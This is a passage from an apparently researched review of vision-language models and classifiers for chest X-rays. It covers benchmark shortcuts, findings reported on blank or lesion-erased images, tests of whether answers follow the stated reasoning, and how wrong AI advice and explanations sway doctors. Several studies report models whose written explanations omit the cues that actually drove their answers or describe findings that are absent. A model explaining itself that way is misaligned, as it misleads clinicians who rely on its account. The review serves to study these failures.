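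These percentages make the problem look somewhat larger than it is, because they include lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scored 80% with images and guessed at random without them would still keep 63% of its accuracy. But luck can't explain everything, because the microscopy questions have five options, so guessing would get about 20% of them right, less than half of GPT-5.1's score.

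The team trained a small text-only language model, with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark on chest X-rays, with all the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model in the comparison, and the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its written explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

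A model that never received a film can't have learned to read one, so the questions must contain clues to many of the answers. If the correct options tended to be longer or more carefully qualified than the wrong ones, for example, a model could learn that pattern from 100,000 examples without anyone noticing. So a high score on this benchmark doesn't establish that a model can read chest X-rays. The radiologists presumably had no similar practice on the questions, so their lower score is weak evidence about their skill.

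A model might use the film when it has one and rely on the wording of the question when it doesn't. Asadi and colleagues say explicitly that answering correctly without a film doesn't show that a model ignores the films it is given. When Lotfinia and colleagues swapped in films with the opposite label, four systems changed about half of their correct answers. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that researchers can't tell from the output alone whether a model with an image relied on the text, so they have to compare its responses with and without the image. Even if the responses are identical, the model may have used the film, since the film and the question may both point to the right answer.

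One proposed remedy is to discard every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues did this for three benchmarks and kept only 23–26% of the questions. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the microscopy benchmark then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below chance. The method probably overcorrects, because it removes questions whose wording suggests the right answer but keeps those whose wording suggests a wrong one. A model that used both image and text would therefore look worse than it is.

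Telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess is a weaker check. GPT-5.1 scored lower under that instruction than when it answered as though the image were there, so developers who screen questions this way will miss some that give away the answer.

### How radiologists score the explanations

Sharma and colleagues checked explanations against 300 films from CheXthought, half of them normal, to find out how often explanations are wrong when the model does have the film. The explanations came from human readers, GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and MedGemma 1.5. Three senior radiologists who had not helped to build the dataset scored them from 1 to 5 without being told the source of each one.

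| What the radiologists scored | Human readers | GPT 5.2 | MedGemma 1.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness of findings | 4.67 | 4.25 | 4.17 | 4.03 |
| Support for conclusions | 4.84 | 4.37 | 3.99 | 4.26 |
| Factual accuracy | 4.88 | 4.19 | 4.12 | 3.83 |
| Location | 4.88 | 3.79 | 4.34 | 3.50 |
| Overall | 4.81 | 4.14 | 4.13 | 3.89 |

The largest gaps were in factual accuracy and location. For example, an explanation might describe a central line that isn't there, or place an opacity in the right lung when it is in the left.

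Normal films inflate the location scores of GPT 5.2 and Claude, since a film without disease has little to locate. GPT 5.2's score fell from 4.20 on normal films to 3.42 on films with disease, and Claude's fell from 4.07 to 2.96. MedGemma's rose from 4.03 to 4.62. A doctor who used the explanation to find an abnormality would therefore have done better with MedGemma, a small medical model, than with either of the general-purpose models.

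The human readers may have had an advantage, because most films in CheXthought came with clinical context they could use, whereas the models received only the films. The radiologists may also have recognised transcribed speech, even with the names removed. Both problems could inflate the human scores, but neither seems likely to account for the whole gap in location.

The scores also measure only whether an explanation is correct and coherent. For "support for conclusions", the radiologists judged whether the stated findings justified the stated diagnosis, not whether those findings caused the model's answer. "Sharp angles at the lung bases, so no effusion" would score well even if the model had not used the angles.

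Later models still made serious errors when describing images. In one case from the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, a portable chest film showed innumerable metastases in both lungs. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and a Gemini model all read it as pneumonia or COVID-19. When they also received the patient's history, Claude and Gemini recognised the metastases, but GPT-5.4 still described pneumonia. The developer of a competing product chose this case, so it shows that such errors happen but not how common they are.

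### Hiding and blurring the evidence

Sharma and colleagues ran a second set of tests on different models: MedGemma 1.5, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, and two versions of Qwen that the team had trained on CheXthought's human reasoning. One of those two versions was also trained on the readers' cursor positions. These tests did not include GPT 5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5.

When the team asked for an interpretation without supplying an X-ray, all four models, including one trained on radiologists' reasoning, reported disease every time.

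The team then blacked out the region relevant to each diagnosis and counted how often the model still reported the finding.

| Region hidden | MedGemma 1.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Trained on reasoning | Trained on reasoning and cursor positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oedema | 14.3% | 5.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Pneumothorax | 75.0% | 41.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Pleural effusion | 0% | 75.0% | 10% | 20% |
| Pneumonia | 71.4% | 2.6% | 10% | 0% |
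| All findings | 47.4% | 19.6% | 6% | 4% |

MedGemma's low figure for oedema fits the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, where masking also changed most of its correct oedema answers. Its figure for pneumothorax is more worrying, since an explanation that describes a lung edge behind a black rectangle must be false. But some of these percentages may come from very few films, since MedGemma's 14.3% and 71.4% match one and five out of seven.

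A low figure can also mean that a model rarely reports the finding. On other collections, the untrained Qwen model identified the disease on only 4.3% of abnormal films, so its 5.6% for oedema is poor evidence that it had been using the lungs. The test did not include fractures.

A good explanation should also mention when a film is too poor to read. CheXthought's human readers expressed uncertainty in 84.1% of readings of suboptimal films, compared with 44.2% for good ones. MedGemma flagged the problem in only 20% of blurred films and 12% of low-resolution films. The other three models flagged it in every blurred film, but their rates for low-resolution films ranged from 30% to 90%.

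Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, studied this more gradually, using radiology images and photographs of eyes and skin. They took questions that MedGemma answered correctly and confidently, then added noise or blur to the images until it was confidently correct no more often than if it had always given the same answer. At that point, MedGemma still chose a medical answer over "I don't know" in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the images and the type of damage. Some of those images may still have supported the answer, because the cut-off describes the whole set rather than each image.

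Sharma and colleagues also tested statements about change, such as "worsening oedema", by showing MedGemma series of films from the same patients. It described the course of the disease correctly in 59% of series shown in chronological order, but in only 24% when the team reversed the order. A model that compared the films carefully should have been able to describe both, so MedGemma may have been describing what usually happens to patients rather than what the films showed.

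### Newer models and erased findings

*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial models newer than those in the studies above, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Given a plain grey image, none reported a finding, and all nine requested a better image. This looks like a large improvement, but the instructions explicitly offered the option of requesting a better image, which the missing-image tests above did not.

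The models did much worse when an image was present but the finding was gone. The team used software to replace each abnormality with ordinary-looking tissue, leaving the rest of the image unchanged. For a control version, they kept the abnormality and filled in an area of the same shape elsewhere. The models were correct on 82.9% to 88.8% of images that contained the abnormality, but still reported it on 41.1% to 61.6% of images where it had been erased.

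GPT-6 Astra, for example, stopped reporting the abnormality on 41.1% of the erased images and failed to report it on about 10.5% of the controls. The difference of 31 percentage points shows that its answers depended partly on the abnormality itself. For Gemini 4 Argon, the best of the nine, the difference was 47 points.

Specialists examined 36 of the images from which software had erased a finding, and could still see the finding on 16. On the other 20, the nine models reported the erased finding 43.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 56.1%). This is the fairest estimate of how often they described something that wasn't there, but it comes from 20 images that include colonoscopies and scans as well as X-rays. Most of the questions also asked for a yes or no rather than a description. Gurram and colleagues left out diffuse chest findings because software can't cleanly erase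 them, so the study provides no evidence about oedema.

### Does the answer follow from the reasoning?

Even if a model's explanation is accurate, the model might have given the same answer without it. Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Position, Not Provenance* by changing the explanation and checking whether the answer changed too. They used LLaVA-Med and an earlier version of MedGemma than the one Sharma and colleagues tested.

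Suppose a model is asked whether the heart is enlarged. It writes that the cardiac silhouette appears enlarged and answers yes. A second model changes "enlarged" to "normal" and records that the answer should now be no. The researchers then replace the first model's reasoning with the edited sentence and let that model write only the answer. If it answers no, it has followed the edit. They also try presenting the same edited text as outside evidence.

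| Share of answers that followed the edit | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Presented as outside evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Placed as the model's own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Own reasoning, edits to whether a finding is present | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| Own reasoning, edits to left or right | 17.2% | 47.4% |

Rewording the reasoning without changing any facts altered at most 3.3% of answers when the text was presented as the model's own, so the models were responding to the content. The written reasoning could therefore determine the answer in a majority of cases. In most of the remaining cases, the answer stayed the same, as expected if the stated finding had played no part in it. LLaVA-Med followed edits to the stated side least often. MedGemma followed edits to density (38.5%) and location (42.1%) even less often than edits to the side. The figures for the side come from only 29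 and 38 questions.

These results are less reassuring than they appear. LLaVA-Med's explanations averaged 10.7 words, and a sentence that short often comes close to stating the answer. If a model writes "the heart is normal" and then denies that the heart is enlarged, its answer is merely consistent with its explanation. The image also stayed the same when the explanation was edited, so when a model followed the edit, its answer often matched a false sentence rather than the image. When the researchers presented the edits as outside evidence, MedGemma's accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 71.8% to 47.6%. It followed the edits more often when a grey rectangle replaced the image (68.3%, up from 55.9%), so the real image had made it less likely to follow them.

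The test also covers only whether the answer depends on the explanation, not whether the explanation came from the image. A model's reasoning can determine its answer even if that reasoning has little to do with the patient. LLaVA-Med followed most of the edits here, but in the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues it answered yes to every question, regardless of the X-ray.

Both models are small and open. The strongest version of the test requires open models because researchers have to insert text in the middle of the model's response. The questions came from VQA-RAD, which mixes chest X-rays with CT and MRI scans of the head and abdomen, so the rates for chest X-rays alone could differ.

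### Cues the explanation leaves out

Editing an explanation can't reveal a cue that the explanation never mentioned. To find one, researchers can add a cue to the image, then check whether the model's answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the cue. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond What They Say*, using everyday and artificial images rather than medical ones.

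In the main test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to name the colour of a polygon. The researchers took 50 pictures that it had answered correctly and added marks endorsing a wrong colour. The model then chose the wrong colour on 44 of them, and its explanations for 40 of those 44 never mentioned the marks. They described the polygon as having the wrong colour, as if the model had seen it.

The researchers then added a written hint that endorsed the same wrong colour. Explanations mentioned at least one cue far more often, and only six wrong answers came with explanations that mentioned none. But the model chose the wrong colour more often than before, on 49 of the 50 pictures. In 35 of those cases, the explanation mentioned the written hint but not the marks. Asking the model to list its evidence and acknowledge any cues eliminated the unacknowledged errors on 40 matched pictures, but the model still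 got 39 wrong.

The result varied between models, and a mark that endorses an answer is a cruder cue than anything on an ordinary chest film. Even so, a model that mentions a cue has not necessarily resisted it. This matters for chest drains because radiologists routinely list tubes and devices in their reports. A model trained on those reports may well write "right chest drain in place" whether or not it relied on the drain to report a pneumothorax, and a doctor couldn't tell from that sentence whether it had.

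Showing a heat map beside the text does not reliably fill this gap. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) finds that existing attribution methods, including those based on attention and gradients, often fail to identify the visual evidence behind these models' answers. A more direct check is to remove the drain from the film and see whether the model still reports a pneumothorax.

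## How far does wrong AI advice mislead doctors?

Wrong advice from a classifier usually harms a patient only if the doctor accepts it. A radiologist who sees that the software has mistaken a skin fold for a pneumothorax can leave the pneumothorax out of the report.

### How the experiments work

Most studies of how often doctors catch wrong AI advice use images with a known diagnosis. The researchers attach correct advice to most of the images and wrong advice to the rest, then tell the doctors that the advice came from AI. Often the researchers make up the advice themselves so they can choose which cases get wrong advice.

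Better studies also measure how doctors do without advice. Usually the same doctors read the same images with and without it, several weeks apart so that they forget the images. Simpler studies only compare cases with correct advice to cases with wrong advice, which can make wrong advice look more harmful than it is. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time alone, 90% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. Wrong advice lowers the doctor's accuracy by 20 points, but a simpler study would show a 40-point gap.

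The main studies below also plant errors in 13% to 30% of cases, because rare errors would take thousands of readings to study. This makes the total damage larger than it would be with software that errs less often, but it doesn't necessarily exaggerate how often doctors accept a given error. Doctors may become suspicious if they keep noticing mistakes, and may stop checking after seeing the software get 200 films right in a row. Planted errors may also differ from real ones, which tend to cluster in particular films, such as those of patients with a pneumothorax and no drain.

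### The same advice from a person and from AI

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, asked 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine to read eight chest X-ray cases online. Each case came with a short history and advice that gave findings and a diagnosis. The advice was wrong in two cases. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI model, and the rest read that it came from an experienced radiologist.

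Radiologists' accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with correct advice, and other doctors' accuracy was 38 points lower. Whether they thought the advice came from AI or a colleague made no significant difference to accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from AI, so they trusted the AI less but relied on it about as much.

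| Response to the two wrong diagnoses | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected both | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Rejected one | 44.2% | 41.0% |
| Accepted both | 27.5% | 41.7% |

These figures imply that radiologists accepted about 50% of the wrong advice and the other doctors about 62%. Gaube and colleagues describe the doctors who accepted both wrong diagnoses as susceptible, but each doctor saw only two, so accepting both could mostly be luck. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of accepting each wrong diagnosis, 25% would accept both and 25% would reject both, which is close to what happened.

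The experiment had no condition without advice, so it can't show how much of the 40-point gap came from wrong advice. The scoring also gave doctors credit for rejecting a wrong diagnosis even if their own alternative was wrong, so their true accuracy on those cases was probably lower. The doctors were answering a 10–15 minute survey, with a raffle as payment, rather than treating patients.

Wrong advice was especially damaging in two cases that tested known blind spots, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. Gaube and colleagues thought doctors who used the viewer's zoom and contrast tools should have found a hiatus hernia, a small pneumothorax and a broken rib. One plausible explanation is that doctors who are given a diagnosis look for signs that support it and then stop searching. The plausible findings listed with the wrong diagnoses would have made this easier.

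### Reading the same films with and without false results

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) included a baseline without AI, which Gaube and colleagues lacked. Six radiologists at one site read the same 90 frontal chest films in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the films showed lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, each film came with a result of "normal" or "abnormal", supposedly from a different AI program each session. The results were the same in all three sessions, and were wrong for four films with cancer and eight without. The team excluded one radiologist who had partly seen through the cover story.

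The table gives the error rates on those 12 films.

| Session | Missed cancers | Unneeded CT requests |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result stays on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result not saved | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result stays on file, with a box around suspicious areas | 20.7% | 80.5% |

So radiologists made errors with false AI results that they would not have made alone. The size of the effect is much less certain, because five radiologists reading four films gives only 20 readings per session, and the 95% confidence interval for the 33.0% runs from 21.5% to 46.9%. The eight clear films must also have looked suspicious, since the radiologists wanted a CT for about half of them without any AI. The radiologists did better with correct AI results than without AI.

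The supposed software drew a box only on films it called abnormal, so the four cancers it missed never had a box. Oddly, the radiologists missed fewer of these cancers in the session with boxes (20.7% against 33.0%). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on other films and left more attention for the unmarked ones. Practice could also explain the difference, because the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same films for the fourth time.

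Radiologists also accepted more false alarms when they believed the AI result would stay in the patient's file (86.0% versus 80.5%), probably because disagreeing with a recorded AI finding looks risky if the patient later sues. Nobody could sue over this experiment, so the effect might well be larger in a hospital.

### Evidence from mammography

The largest drops in accuracy come from breast imaging rather than chest X-rays. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the size of each group.

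| Experience | Readers | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers acknowledged having no comparison with reading without AI. The 60-point fall among inexperienced readers is therefore the difference between getting correct and wrong advice, and the effect of wrong advice alone is probably smaller. Choosing an exact category is also harder than deciding whether something is there, so a reader torn between two neighbouring categories may reasonably let the software decide. The interface could also show a heat map, but that evidently didn't prevent these errors. Only an experiment that varies the explanation can show whether it made any difference.

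In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) objects that 12 errors in 40 cases is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. The objection is fair if the study is used to estimate overall harm in breast screening. It is less convincing for positive flags on chest X-rays, since about half or more of those that Chapagai and colleagues checked were false alarms.

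An eye-tracking study examined the opposite error, in which the AI misses a cancer. Ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Sánchez reports that their median sensitivity for the cancers the AI missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The test set contained more AI errors than a clinic would see, but the study is better evidence of harm than the mammogram ratings because it compared reading with and without AI. Explanations may not help with this kind of error, since a classifier that misses a rib fracture may show no heat map or description for the doctor to question.

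### Average effects on chest X-rays

Other studies find that AI helps on average. In *Diagnostic effect of artificial intelligence solution for referable thoracic abnormalities*, 12 physicians read 230 chest films with and without a commercial product, four weeks apart, and their average AUROC rose from 0.861 to 0.886. *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis* reports that the average score of 111 radiologists rose from 597 to 619 with AI. The second study is weaker evidence because everyone read 50 films without AI and then a different 50 with it, so practice or easier films could explain the gain. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians’ Performance*, a review of chest CT and X-ray studies, also found that readers generally did better with AI.

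The best evidence of benefit in practice again comes from breast screening. Sánchez reports that in the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised more than 105,000 women, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard reading. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common with AI.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran a much larger experiment on chest films and found no average benefit from AI assistance. The 227 radiologists read films with and without probabilities from the CheXpert classifier, and with and without the patient's history. The probabilities were real, so the errors were the classifier's own. The team measured accuracy as agreement with the averaged judgement of five chest specialists. The main results cover two broad categories, airspace opacity and abnormalities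 of the heart and central chest, so they provide little evidence about fractures.

The classifier had an AUROC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Optimally combining its output with each radiologist's own judgement would have given an AUROC of 0.88. The radiologists moved their probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's output, but their average accuracy did not significantly improve. In contrast, the patient's history reduced their average error by 4%.

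The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI helped when it was confident that a finding was absent, but did harm when its predicted probability was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who had confidently ruled out a finding.

### Too little weight, and double counting

Agarwal and colleagues explain these results with a model of how a radiologist combines two pieces of evidence. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

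$$\text{final log-odds} = b \times (\text{evidence from the AI}) + d \times (\text{the radiologist's own log-odds})$$

Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence roughly a quarter of the weight it deserved. This underreliance can't explain the harm, because a radiologist whose only mistake was giving good evidence too little weight would still gain something from it.

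The harm comes from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 10% of patients have an opacity, and a faint shadow on one film leads the radiologist to put the chance at 30%. The classifier responds to the same shadow and also gives 30%. This adds no new evidence, so the radiologist should stay at 30%. But because 30% is well above the usual 10%, it looks like separate evidence of an opacity. A radiologist with the estimated weights would move up to about 40%, and one who gave the AI full weight would move up to 62%. Underweighting the AI therefore limits the damage from double counting, and simply persuading radiologists to trust the software more could make things worse.

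The team had not registered this analysis in advance, but the model fits how radiologists responded when the classifier gave a probability between 20% and 60%. On average, they raised their own estimates, whereas the best combination of the evidence would have lowered them.

A difference in tasks may explain why radiologists underweight AI here but accepted half of the wrong diagnoses in the experiment by Gaube and colleagues. A radiologist given a probability of 30% must decide what to conclude from it, while Gaube and colleagues gave doctors a finished diagnosis and asked whether they agreed. The same doctors can also both accept wrong advice and underweight correct advice. The figures from Gaube and colleagues imply that radiologists rejected about 10% of the correct diagnoses, and the other doctors about 25%.

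Doctors reject AI advice in other settings too. In *Navigating the Spectrum*, a study of chest X-rays in clinical use, the AI alone reported 1.7 times as many positive findings as radiologists did with its help. The radiologists must therefore have rejected at least 41% of its positive findings, although many of those were probably false. Underreliance is clearer in endoscopy. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that doctors examining the gullet disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases.

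### Does experience protect?

Experience seems to help doctors resist wrong advice. When the AI was wrong in the mammography study, the very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. However, the study had only five very experienced readers, and they were still wrong more than half the time.

A study of brain scans found a similar effect with real software errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without commercial software that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery). The software raised a false alarm on half the scans. Inexperienced readers were certain that no aneurysm was present at 63.3% of the falsely marked spots without the software, but at only 23.3% with it. The figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced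 readers, which was not a significant change, and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers. Each group had only three readers. Two of the nine said they would feel compelled to follow up the software's findings for legal reasons even when they doubted them.

But experience doesn't predict who benefits from AI overall. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) used data from the same project as Agarwal and colleagues, covering 140 radiologists and 15 findings. The effect of AI on a radiologist's average error ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better on a 100-point scale. Years of experience didn't predict where a radiologist fell in that range, and neither did specialising in chest imaging or having used AI before.

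Weaker radiologists didn't reliably gain more from AI either. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on the same films, weaker readers seemed to gain the most, but the relationship was no longer significant when they used separate films for the two measurements. Using the same films can exaggerate weaker readers' gains because a radiologist who misjudges several films through bad luck will tend to do better on them the next time, with or without AI.

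These findings are compatible because the overall effect depends on whether doctors accept correct advice as well as whether they resist wrong advice. Experienced doctors who resist wrong advice may also resist correct advice. In the endoscopy study, experienced examiners were more likely than others to switch to a wrong answer despite correct AI advice. Inexperienced readers of the brain scans accepted more false alarms, but they found every aneurysm with the software, up from 69% without it. If a hospital gave AI only to its senior staff, they would probably accept fewer of its errors, but the hospital might lose much of the benefit.

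### Advice and draft reports from language models

Language models give doctors an argument along with a diagnosis. Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital tested this with ten readers and 100 chest cases, including CT, MRI and PET scans as well as X-rays, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* (2026). In one setup, GPT-5 received radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right 76% of the time. In the other, GPT-4o received the images themselves and was right 27% of the time.

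Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions, with an odds ratio of 0.54. At that ratio, a reader who would otherwise accept 40% of them would accept about 26%. Readers were more likely to accept wrong suggestions when the rationales were better written, with an odds ratio of 1.71, which would raise 40% to about 53%. In one case, the model diagnosed the wrong kind of tumour in the chest wall but argued for it well, and four of five readers accepted it. In another, three of five readers began with a wrong diagnosis, and all five chose the right one after they saw the model's answer.

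The team did not assign rationale quality at random, so the wrong answers with good rationales may simply have been more plausible. The two setups also differed in model, input and accuracy, so it is hard to say what caused any difference between them.

Some products now draft the report for the radiologist to edit. Jonathan Huang and colleagues at Northwestern University tested such a system on X-rays in live practice. Morton reports in *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* that it made documentation 15.5% more efficient with no decrease in clinical accuracy. The researchers compared these X-rays with similar ones that radiologists had reported without the system, rather than with a randomised group.

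A more recent system, First Read, received a Breakthrough Device Designation from the US Food and Drug Administration in June, according to its developer, Aidoc (2026). This designation is not clearance for sale. In *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors*, Yesil (2026) reports an evaluation of more than 20,000 images in which clinically significant discrepancies fell by 31% for chest X-rays and 45% for CT when clinicians used First Read's drafts. These figures are provisional because Yesil doesn't describe the comparison group, name the people who judged the discrepancies or say how often the drafts were wrong. Averages also can't show how often radiologists signed a wrong draft.

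### How average benefit and harm coexist

A doctor can become more accurate overall with AI while doing much worse whenever it is wrong. If the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, its advice adds *g* points of accuracy when it is right, and it costs *h* points when it is wrong, the overall change is

$$\Delta = (1-e)\,g - e\,h$$

Suppose that correct advice raises a doctor's accuracy by 8 percentage points, wrong advice lowers it by 30, and the AI is wrong on 10% of films. The net gain is 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 30, or 4.2 points. On 1,000 films, the doctor gets 72 more right because of good advice and 30 more wrong because of bad advice. The break-even error rate is *g*/(*g* + *h*), where *g* is the gain from correct advice and *h* is the loss from wrong advice. In this example it is 21%. If the AI errs more often than that on a hospital's patients, doctors who respond to its advice in the same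 way will do worse than they would alone.

The formula also applies to each group of patients separately. Suppose software that relies on chest drains is wrong about 40% of patients with an untreated pneumothorax. With the same values of *g* and *h*, accuracy would fall by 7.2 points in that group, even if the hospital's overall accuracy improved.

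## Do explanations help doctors catch AI errors?

The usual argument for showing explanations is that they help doctors tell correct advice from wrong advice. In the formula above, a useful explanation would reduce *h*, the accuracy lost to wrong advice, without reducing *g*, the accuracy gained from correct advice. To test this, researchers have to show doctors the same advice with different explanations or none, and some of the advice has to be wrong.

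### Correct and incorrect explanations

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) reports the most informative experiment of this kind on chest films. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each participant read 80 films in four blocks of 20. The AI advice came alone in one block, with a heat map in another, with a written explanation in a third, and with both in the fourth. The AI named one finding per film, such as pneumonia or oedema, and participants rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The advice was right for 70% of the films.

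A single classifier made all the predictions, so differences between the blocks should come from the explanations. Participants believed that each block used a different AI model. The heat maps were produced with Grad-CAM, and the text was written by a language model that received the classifier's prediction and the image features. If the classifier wrongly predicted pneumonia, the language model would therefore write what radiologists write when they see pneumonia.

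Three radiologists scored each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much of it was clinically correct for that X-ray. Kayser and colleagues then split the explanations into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half. Each half includes cases where the AI's advice was right and cases where it was wrong, which gives four kinds of case. The oedema examples in the table are invented.

| Advice | Explanation | Name | Example in which the AI reports oedema |
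|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Higher-scoring | Convincing | The film shows oedema, and the text describes the haze around both hila |
| Right | Lower-scoring | Confusing | The film shows oedema, but the text describes a large effusion that isn't there |
| Wrong | Lower-scoring | Revealing | The lungs are clear, but the text describes septal lines |
| Wrong | Higher-scoring | Misleading | The patient has pneumonia, and the text accurately describes hazy patches in both lungs |

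Pneumonia and oedema can cause the same pale patches, so a doctor who checks the text in the last example against the film will find it accurate, even though the diagnosis is wrong.

Participants did better in the convincing and revealing cases, where the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice. In those cases, a heat map and text together raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points compared with no explanation and by 4.5 points compared with a heat map alone. In the confusing and misleading cases, where the quality didn't match, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points.

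The misleading cases expose a problem with judging explanations by how well they match radiologists' features. If a developer made the explanations more accurate without improving the classifier, some revealing cases would become misleading, and doctors would lose a warning that the AI was wrong. The experiment suggests that this matters, at least for text explanations. When the advice was wrong but the text scored relatively well, participants agreed with the AI 10.1 points more often than without an explanation.

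### Why text was more persuasive

Across all cases where the AI's advice was wrong, participants' accuracy was 6.2 points lower with text explanations than with heat maps, and 7.3 points lower than with both together. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when its advice came with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other types of explanation.

Text had one advantage over heat maps when the advice was right but the explanation was poor. Accuracy was 6.6 points higher with text in those cases, because participants were more willing to accept a poor sentence than a poor map. The gains and losses roughly cancelled, and the four blocks did not differ significantly across all the films.

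An explanation can raise overall accuracy without helping anyone catch an error. Suppose that it makes doctors agree with the AI *k* points more often, whether the AI is right or wrong, and that the question is whether a finding is present, so a doctor who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, overall accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = a\,k - (1-a)\,k = (2a-1)\,k$$

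If an AI is right 70% of the time and explanations make doctors accept its advice 5 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong, the doctors' overall accuracy rises by 2 points even though they are no better at telling good advice from bad. Researchers therefore need to report results for right and wrong advice separately.

Participants ranked the four versions from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The average rank was 1.85 for text alone, 2.05 for text with a heat map, 2.98 for no explanation and 3.11 for heat maps alone. Participants also judged the model with heat maps to be 17% less accurate, on average, than the model with text, although the two were equally accurate. A hospital that chose its software by asking doctors which explanation they preferred would probably choose text alone, the version with which doctors did worst when the AI's advice was wrong.

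The heat maps may have been unpopular partly because their faults are easy to see. When participants rightly rejected the advice, they rated heat maps as more useful the less correct the maps were. A red patch over the wrong part of the chest is an obvious warning. A sentence about septal lines reads just as fluently when there are none, so the reader has to search the film to check it.

These results need some caution because several effects were no longer significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons, although the benefit of combining text and heat maps in the convincing and revealing cases remained significant. Radiologists might also be better than these participants at noticing that a sentence doesn't fit the film. Participants took longer when they had explanations to read, spending 43.1 seconds per film with both kinds and 36.0 seconds with none, a difference that would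 add about 12 minutes to a list of 100 films.

### Marked boxes and example images

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Maryland compared two other kinds of explanation in an experiment with 220 US physicians. Of these, 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine, and most were still in training. In each of eight cases, the physicians looked at a chest film with a short history, then saw advice that supposedly came from an AI system. The advice was right in six cases.

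Some physicians saw a box around the area that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The others saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis beside the patient's film, with a note that the software had found the two similar. The table gives the share of correct diagnoses, including for the rib fracture and pulmonary oedema cases.

| Case and advice | Boxes | Example images |
|---|---|---|
| All cases, right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
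| All cases, wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Rib fracture, right advice | 64% | 46% |
| Rib fracture, AI reports a lung nodule | 22% | 6.5% |
| Oedema, right advice | 99% | 90% |
| Oedema, AI reports pneumonia | 17% | 20% |

Boxes were clearly better when the advice was right. When it was wrong, physicians with boxes did slightly worse, but the difference was not significant. Because the advice was right 75% of the time, the overall accuracy would be

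$$0.75 \times 92.8 + 0.25 \times 23.6 \approx 75.5 \quad\text{with boxes}$$

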